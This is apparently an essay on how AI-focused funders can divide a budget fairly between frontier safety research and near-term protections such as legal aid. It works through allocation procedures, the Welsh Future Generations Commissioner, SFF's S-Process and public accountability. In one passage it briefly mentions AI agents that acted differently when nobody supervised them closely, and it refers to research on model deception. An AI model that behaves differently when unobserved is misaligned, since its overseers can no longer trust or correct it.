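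Concern for **equality** could favour spending on people alive today. If later generations will be richer, money does more good now, because a poor person gains more from $100 than a rich one. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that longtermists should care much more about sustainable growth than about inequality, since growth compounds. After a century, an economy that grows by 2% a year is about seven times its original size, while one that grows by 1% is less than three times. Schmidt and co-author Daan Juijn reply that more equal societies probably emit less carbon and are harder for elites to capture, so reducing inequality may also help people in the distant future.

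Legitimacy is harder to reconcile with longtermism. Common theories differ on whether a government's right to rule requires its citizens' consent, a fair democratic procedure, or laws it can justify to all reasonable citizens. Few voters have chosen longtermist priorities. Ross Mittiga argues that a grave enough emergency can make unusual powers legitimate, but Schmidt and Barrett warn that a government that declared a permanent emergency for the sake of the future could become the tyranny that longtermists fear.

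Perhaps governments must also justify themselves to future people. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that we rule over them, because they can repeal our laws. His argument holds up well for tax policy, but nobody could reverse extinction, and the subjects of a permanent AI regime could not end it. The argument is therefore weakest in the cases that matter most to longtermists.

One principle for deciding who gets a vote in a democracy is to include everyone a decision affects. If that covered 10¹⁴ future people, they would outnumber the 8 billion people alive today by 12,500 to one, and whoever cast their votes would win every election. It is therefore much safer to give future people a voice than to give their representatives votes in proportion to their numbers.

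There is some evidence that democracies serve later generations better than dictatorships do. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Wealth might explain part of that, since rich countries are often democratic and can better afford to plan. Experts may not be much better than the public at predicting the distant future, which is another reason not to give them control.

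### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

A 2015 Welsh law gives future people some representation, although they cannot vote. It requires the main public bodies in Wales to set well-being goals and consider the long-term effects of what they do. Official guidance asks these bodies to look at least ten years ahead, and preferably 25, which is far shorter than planning for the year 30,000.

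The law also created a commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they protect later generations and makes recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to reach the same goal, and must publish its response. The commissioner can't fine anyone, veto a budget or cancel a project.

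The office has cost roughly £1.5 million a year, about 50p per person in Wales. Ministers fund it, so the commissioner depends on the government that the office most often needs to criticise.

The best-known case was a proposed motorway that would have cost more than £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands near Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it and told the public inquiry that the government was misinterpreting the 2015 law. The inspector recommended building the road anyway. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the plan, citing the cost and giving more weight to environmental damage than the inspector had.

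Howe put the interests of later generations on the public record, and the final decision was the one she wanted. But Drakeford said the cost alone was enough reason to refuse, so Howe may not have changed the result. Drivers stuck in traffic around Newport were among those the decision hurt, and they could vote against the government that made it.

The courts have given the law little force. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, describing its duties as deliberately vague and aspirational. But a stronger office might not last. Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could ask for time to comment on bills, then let the post lapse after one term when members came to resent the interference.

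### What would make a representative answerable?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed that the Trusteeship Council, which had overseen territories on their way to self-government, should promote the interests of future generations, Devex reports. The people of those territories could petition the council, but future people can't complain about their trustees, so living people have to supervise the trustees for them.

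The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has a limited term and can demand reasons but can't impose a policy, so elected politicians remain responsible for any sacrifice made for future people. An office that represented future people in AI policy would also need funding that neither ministers nor AI companies could cut off when they disliked its advice. Its remit should focus on harms that almost any future person would want to avoid, such as permanent tyranny, rather than on one philosopher's idea of an ideal future.

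People alive today can't check whether an office representing future generations is right about the year 2300. But the office could publish predictions that people can check within a few years, such as which dangerous behaviour a new test will find or which company will change its practices as a result. If the predictions keep failing, its next warning should count for less. The people its recommendations would harm, including those who would lose legal aid, should also get a hearing.

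Private foundations could accept some of the same supervision. Crary wants to keep private money out of politics, journalism and education, but that would also cut funding for groups that investigate AI companies. Instead, a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot and hear evidence from specialists, could review a foundation's priorities. Its members might be reluctant to back unfamiliar ideas, and in the mid-2010s they might well have rejected AI safety. A foundation could therefore let the assembly limit what the foundation may ask living people to give up, and let foundation staff choose individual grants.

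## How could a funder divide a fixed budget fairly?

An assembly can review a foundation's priorities only if the foundation has some rule for setting them. Suppose the hypothetical foundation now has $100 million to spend on AI in the United States, and three applicants each ask for all of it: the deception team, the legal-aid service, and a consumer group that would make sure banks call customers back before large transfers.

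The figures for legal aid and the bank rule are scaled up from the earlier ones. For the research, assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and assume that $1 billion would remove a thousandth of that chance. That effect is a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill guessed and about 80 times the one in Jones's baseline.

| Applicant | Who gains from $100 million | Average gain per person | Total |
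|---|---|---|---|
| Deception research | 330 million Americans | A 1-in-10-million cut in the risk of death, worth $1.30 | $429 million |
| Bank rule | 100 million customers, of whom 25,000 avoid losing $8,000 | $2 | $200 million |
| Legal aid | 14,000 clients | $7,000 | $98 million |

These totals leave out future generations, whose numbers would swamp everything else. They also assume, for now, that each applicant can use its last dollar as well as its first. Five procedures would then divide the money like this:

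| Procedure | Research | Bank rule | Legal aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected benefit | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| Count gains to the worst-off five times | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Satisfy the strongest individual claims first | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Draw a weighted lottery for the whole sum | 59% chance | 28% chance | 13% chance |
| Split by confidence in each moral outlook | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |

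A foundation that maximises expected benefit funds the research because its total is higher. The main fault of this method is that one unmeasurable guess can shift the whole budget. If $1 billion removed 0.045% of the risk instead of 0.1%, the research would be worth $193 million and the bank rule would get all the money.

Some philosophers give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, a view called prioritarianism. If each dollar to a legal-aid client counts five times, the legal-aid total rises to $490 million. Part of that weight reflects how much more a dollar does for a poor person, and the rest is a moral judgement that nobody can measure. At a weight of four, the legal-aid total would be $392 million, and the research would again have the larger total.

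It is also unclear who the worst-off are. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes how institutions allocate resources such as donated organs and housing for homeless people. Some help those in greatest need, some those who will be best off afterwards, and some those who will gain the most. The legal-aid clients are in the greatest need today. But someone who dies in a catastrophe at 30 loses far more than $7,000, so a funder who considers how badly a life could go might put that person first.

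Choosing legal aid gives up $331 million of unweighted benefit, a loss that researchers call the price of fairness. Das and two colleagues found that this loss is often smaller when an institution helps those who will gain the most than when it helps the most vulnerable first. Transplant systems still commonly put sicker patients first. Das explains that passing over these patients would leave others feeling that society could abandon them too.

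Satisfying the strongest individual claims first also favours legal aid, but here the reason is that each client stands to gain the most. On the ex ante view, a client's $7,000 is a stronger claim than a bank customer's $2 or an American's $1.30 worth of safety, however many customers and Americans there are. If the research would save 33,000 lives on average instead of 33, each American would gain $1,300 worth of safety, and the clients would still come first. The procedure's main fault is that it ignores how many people would benefit. It also might never fund prevention, because new scams and wrongful decisions produce new clients every year, and their claims would come first.

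The lottery in the table gives each applicant tickets in proportion to its total benefit, so every applicant has a real chance. But the foundation must still decide how many tickets each one gets, and giving each applicant one ticket would raise legal aid's chance from 13% to 33%. The draw could also give all $100 million to the applicant the foundation thinks weakest. Ten separate draws for $10 million each would reduce that risk and lower legal aid's chance of getting nothing from 87% to 23%. A lottery works best between people with equal claims. If 50,000 people qualified for legal aid and there was money for 14,000, each could have a 28% chance.

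### Splitting the money between moral outlooks

The last row of the table describes a foundation that is 50% confident in an outlook that puts preventing catastrophe first, 30% in one that puts the worst-off first, and 20% in one that prefers measurable savings for large numbers of people. It divides its budget in the same proportions and spends each share on the project that outlook favours.

Coefficient calls its version of this worldview diversification. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that guide its grants and the advice it gives other donors:

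- Global health and wellbeing looks for measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global catastrophic risk covers unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and technological progress favours improvements in discovery that build on one another.
- The animal-inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals.

Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and admits that it has no precise formula. It says it is urgently growing its work on AI and biosecurity, and has also promised to speed up its giving to global health.

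A good argument against splitting a budget is that an investor who knew which share would rise most would buy nothing else. Real investors spread their money partly to avoid ruin, but a charity has less reason to play safe because one failed project won't bankrupt it. Coefficient Giving accepts this argument but still defends splitting, because it is uncertain about values as well as facts. Campaigns against factory farming may do far more good per dollar than health programmes if animal suffering matters even a little, but they are worthless if it doesn't matter at all. More data won't settle which view is right, and Coefficient doubts that any neutral scale exists for comparing them. It acknowledges that this position is controversial in philosophy, and that splitting the money will fail to do the most good by any single standard.

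It also has practical reasons for working in several fields. It can move money quickly when its opinions change, and lessons from one field sometimes help in another. It thinks smaller donors, or donors with firmer convictions, can sensibly concentrate on one area.

The procedure's main fault is that whoever writes the list of outlooks makes much of the decision. None of Coefficient's four worldviews is specifically about people AI harms now. A deepfake victim in a rich country fits poorly under global health, so her share may be close to zero however Coefficient divides its confidence among the four. People asked to spread percentages over a list also tend to give every item something. A foundation would probably give near-term protections a larger share if it listed "civil rights" and "consumer protection" separately than if it listed them together.

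Outsiders may find it hard to check how a funder has divided its budget. A commenter on *Eric Dalva's quick takes* says Coefficient used to list all its grants but now features only a selection on its website.

### What changes when extra money does less good?

All three procedures that gave one applicant everything assumed that $100 million buys a hundred times as much as $1 million. In practice, funders usually pay for the best projects first, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less. A common way to model this is to have benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. Each doubling then adds the same benefit, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $40 million to $80 million.

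Suppose the foundation gives frontier safety a weight of 3 and near-term protections a weight of 1. Under the logarithmic model, the next dollar is worth the weight divided by the amount already spent:

1. If safety gets *s* million dollars, the next dollar for safety is worth 3/*s*. Near-term protections get the other 100 − *s*, so their next dollar is worth 1/(100 − *s*).
2. Whenever one of these values is higher, the foundation should move money toward it. The best split is where they are equal: 3/*s* = 1/(100 − *s*).
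3. Solving this gives *s* = 75, so safety gets $75 million and near-term protections get $25 million.

If the foundation doubles the weight of near-term protections to 2, the same steps give $60 million and $40 million, a shift of $15 million toward near-term protections.

The split becomes more lopsided if returns fall more slowly. Suppose each doubling of spending divides the value of the next dollar by 2 to the power *k*. The best ratio between the two budgets is then the ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/*k*. The logarithmic model is the case where *k* is 1.

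| *k* | Fall in the next dollar's value when spending doubles | Safety and near-term shares, weights 3 to 1 | Shares, weights 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% and 25% | 60% and 40% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 90% and 10% | 69% and 31% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 98.8% and 1.2% | 83% and 17% |
| 0.1 | 7% | Near-term gets about $1,700 in total | 98.3% and 1.7% |
| 0 | None | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |

If returns are constant, the next dollar for safety is always worth three times the next dollar for near-term protections, so the foundation has no reason to spend anything on the protections. With ordinary weights like these, it would therefore give everything to one cause only if returns hardly fell as spending grew.

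A gift of $1,000 is too small to use up the best funding opportunities in either field, so a small donor can reasonably give it all to one field.

Giving one cause an enormous weight has a similar effect. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, safety had a 4,000-fold advantage over bed nets. If safety counts that much more than the alternative, the alternative gets about $25,000 of the $100 million, even with logarithmic returns. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a real example of this concentration. Its author thinks unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and so funds only work that might delay or avert it.

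#### Other people's money

The best split also depends on what others already spend. Suppose other funders provide $300 million for safety and $20 million for near-term protections. The foundation's $100 million brings the total to $420 million. At weights of 3 to 1, safety should get $315 million of this and near-term protections $105 million. The foundation should therefore give $15 million to safety and $85 million to near-term protections, even though it gives safety three times the weight. These amounts are invented, and a funder would have trouble finding the real ones, because so much spending on near-term protections is part of general police and court budgets.

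Funders who fill gaps in this way can also create bad incentives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) against asking only what one more dollar will do. If donors pay only for what would otherwise collapse, a charity gains by putting its most valuable work at risk. The legal-aid service, for instance, could fund its office refurbishment and threaten to close its deepfake unit. A foundation can reduce the problem by paying a steady share of a good applicant's costs, even when another donor might have covered them.

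### Can one grant serve both aims?

Once a funder has reached its best split, the next dollar does equal good on either side. The funder can therefore judge a project that serves both by adding its benefits to each. Suppose each dollar spent on an incident-reporting system achieves 60% of what it would have achieved in safety research and 60% of what it would have achieved in near-term protections. The total is 120% of what a dollar achieves on either side alone, so the system deserves funding. If the shares were 70% and 20%, the total would be 90%, and the funder would do better to fund projects that serve only one side.

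Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to design evaluations, standards and policy proposals together. They warn that people may cite the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. A funder can guard against this by asking for separate estimates of what a project would do for each aim.

**Incident reporting** helps both sides because a regulator that hears about small failures can warn the people affected and look for signs of larger ones. OpenAI's search of its agents' old records led to the warnings and also revealed what the agents had done when nobody was supervising them closely. But the search could only find harm that left a trace in those records, not a fake nude made with another company's model or a benefit wrongly stopped by a government's own software. Warnings also don't compensate the people harmed.

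The threshold for reporting also affects who benefits. California's 2025 law on frontier models defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Reports based on that definition would seldom help a rejected loan applicant.

**Independent audits** can share some costs but need different tests. An auditor looking for discrimination in hiring software needs data on real applicants, while one looking for deception needs to study the model's behaviour and perhaps its inner workings. Suppose each audit costs $1 million, including $600,000 for secure access and legal agreements that both could use. Doing them together would cost $1.4 million instead of $2 million. But most hiring software does not run on the newest frontier models, so often there would be nothing to share.

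**Liability rules** make a company pay for harm that its system causes, which compensates the victim and gives the company a reason to prevent more harm. They stop working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A developer worth $1 trillion loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, and after extinction nobody could sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The victim of such an accident would receive more money, and the company would pay something for the catastrophe it had risked. But liability does little for someone whose harasser is anonymous or has no money, and she would still need a free lawyer.

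### How do funders decide now?

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. If 60 people directed $1 billion a year, each would handle an average of about $17 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has one of the more formal methods. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, it calls the method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works in four steps:

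1. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, each estimate how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding.
2. They discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
3. The funders make similar estimates of how much they would gain by letting each recommender direct more money.
4. Software combines the estimates into suggested grants. In at least one round the funders could then make final adjustments, as *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* describes.

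For example, a recommender might score the first dollar for one charity at 10, with the score falling steadily to zero at $500,000, and the first dollar for another at 6. The first charity would receive $200,000 before the second received anything, because its score drops to 6 at that point. After that, they would share the money. The reasoning is the same as in the logarithmic model, except that each recommender draws the curves by judgement.

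One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to secure a grant, because the fund does not decide by majority vote. This helps unusual projects that a committee would reject. But recommenders have little time. Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also reserves some money for particular values. In 2025 it had a Main track, a Freedom track and a Fairness track, and the Fairness recommenders included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. For 2026, it planned to assess eligible applications in all three tracks and give $14–28 million in total, with $10–20 million for Main and $4–8 million for Freedom and Fairness together. This resembles worldview diversification on a smaller scale. It ensures that people who care about fairness control part of the budget, although they may still prefer research to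 legal aid.

#### Putting numbers on safety accomplishments

Others have tried to agree on what different achievements are worth. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes how a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods by comparing them with training one extra safety researcher. After he discarded 11 of the 61 responses, the median respondent valued an extra researcher as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker.

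Some results were hard to believe. Respondents valued moving American AI policy from an average outcome to a slightly better one about as much as giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million or producing 32.5 good explanatory videos. One commenter thought this value absurdly low, since the government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another said he might prefer the videos. The blogger recommended the figures only as a very rough starting point.

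In October 2026 he launched a larger survey that asks people to weight about 80 safety accomplishments, as part of an effort to model and perhaps one day automate some grantmaking. An alternative version asks people to predict how he would answer. If their predictions vary as much as their own answers do, much of the variation is probably noise rather than real disagreement about values. Both versions compare safety accomplishments only with one another, so a foundation can't use them to work out how many legal-aid clients a better safety test is worth.

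Forecasts can also help a funder judge how likely a grant is to achieve anything. In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* estimated the chance that particular groups would reach set goals with different amounts of funding, including none. Palisade, for example, would count as successful only if two separate documents from Congress or government agencies cited its findings from after August 2026.

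Anyone can check such a goal later, but it measures recognition better than safety. FutureSearch notes that many laboratories or government institutes already privately use tools from another group, Transluce, but that these uses would not count because nobody has documented them publicly. A charity that wanted to score well would therefore seek citations. Legal aid is much easier to measure, by the money clients receive, so a funder who trusted only measurable results would favour it even if the research did more good.

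### What should a funder tell the people it refuses?

Health services faced this problem long before AI funders did. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would receive dialysis. Das treats the committee as a cautionary tale because its members relied heavily on their own ideas of social worth, which gave much weight to economic status.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin later studied how American health insurers decided whether to pay for new treatments. They doubted that people would ever agree on principles precise enough to settle each case, including on when many small benefits should outweigh one large one. They thought that people who disagreed about this could still accept a fair process. Their standard, which they called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

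- **Published reasons.** Anyone can read the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevant reasons.** The decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to sharing limited resources.
- **Appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Enforcement.** Someone makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

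England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the health service should offer, has drawn on this approach. It publishes its reasoning, and drug companies and patient groups can appeal to a panel.

A foundation could meet the first condition with a short statement. If it split its $100 million by confidence in moral outlooks, as in the last row of the earlier table, it might publish this:

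| | Research: $50 million | Bank rule: $20 million | Legal aid: $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Potentially everyone in the United States | Customers of the banks we monitor | People who lost money through faulty automated decisions |
| How much? | A 1-in-20-million cut in each person's risk of death | About 5,000 people avoid losing $8,000 | About 4,200 people recover $7,000 |
| How surely? | Our own guess, with no track record behind it | Likely, if banks comply | Very likely for most clients |
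| When? | Unknown, possibly decades from now | Within a year | Within two years |
| Whom are we refusing? | Everyone who would have had a further cut of the same size | About 20,000 more people whom scammers will rob | About 9,800 more clients |

Funders are most likely to leave out the last row. It follows from the earlier figures, since the whole $100 million would have helped 14,000 legal-aid clients. *Open Thread 441* describes a public website, grantmaking.ai, where donors and reviewers can share evaluations of projects that aim to reduce existential risk. The site makes it easier to compare safety projects with each other, but not with what the same money could have done for someone outside the field.

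Relevance is harder to satisfy. A board member's friendship with an applicant is plainly irrelevant, but fair-minded people disagree about whether the possible lives of 10²⁴ future people are a good enough reason to refuse someone help today. The foundation could publish two sets of totals, one counting only people alive now and one including later generations, along with the weight it gave to each. A reader who rejects the longtermist argument could then see whether the decision depends on it.

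The foundation could limit appeals to factual mistakes, undeclared conflicts of interest and failures to follow its own published weights, since reconsidering every rejected application on its merits would be unworkable. It would need to hold back some money, because an appeal is pointless once the whole budget is spent. If it held back $3 million, a legal-aid service that proved the staff had miscounted its clients could still get funding to help about 420 of them.

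Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate. Das describes research showing that checking people's claims afterwards can encourage them to tell the truth when they compete for scarce help. The foundation could audit a random sample of its grants and publish what each achieved next to what the applicant had promised.

Enforcement is the weakest condition for a private foundation, because a rejected applicant usually can't sue it for giving poor reasons. The foundation could hire an outside reviewer on a fixed-term contract that allows the reviewer to publish criticism and prevents the foundation from dismissing them early. If the foundation funds AI safety with shares in AI companies, someone who doesn't hold such shares should choose the reviewer.
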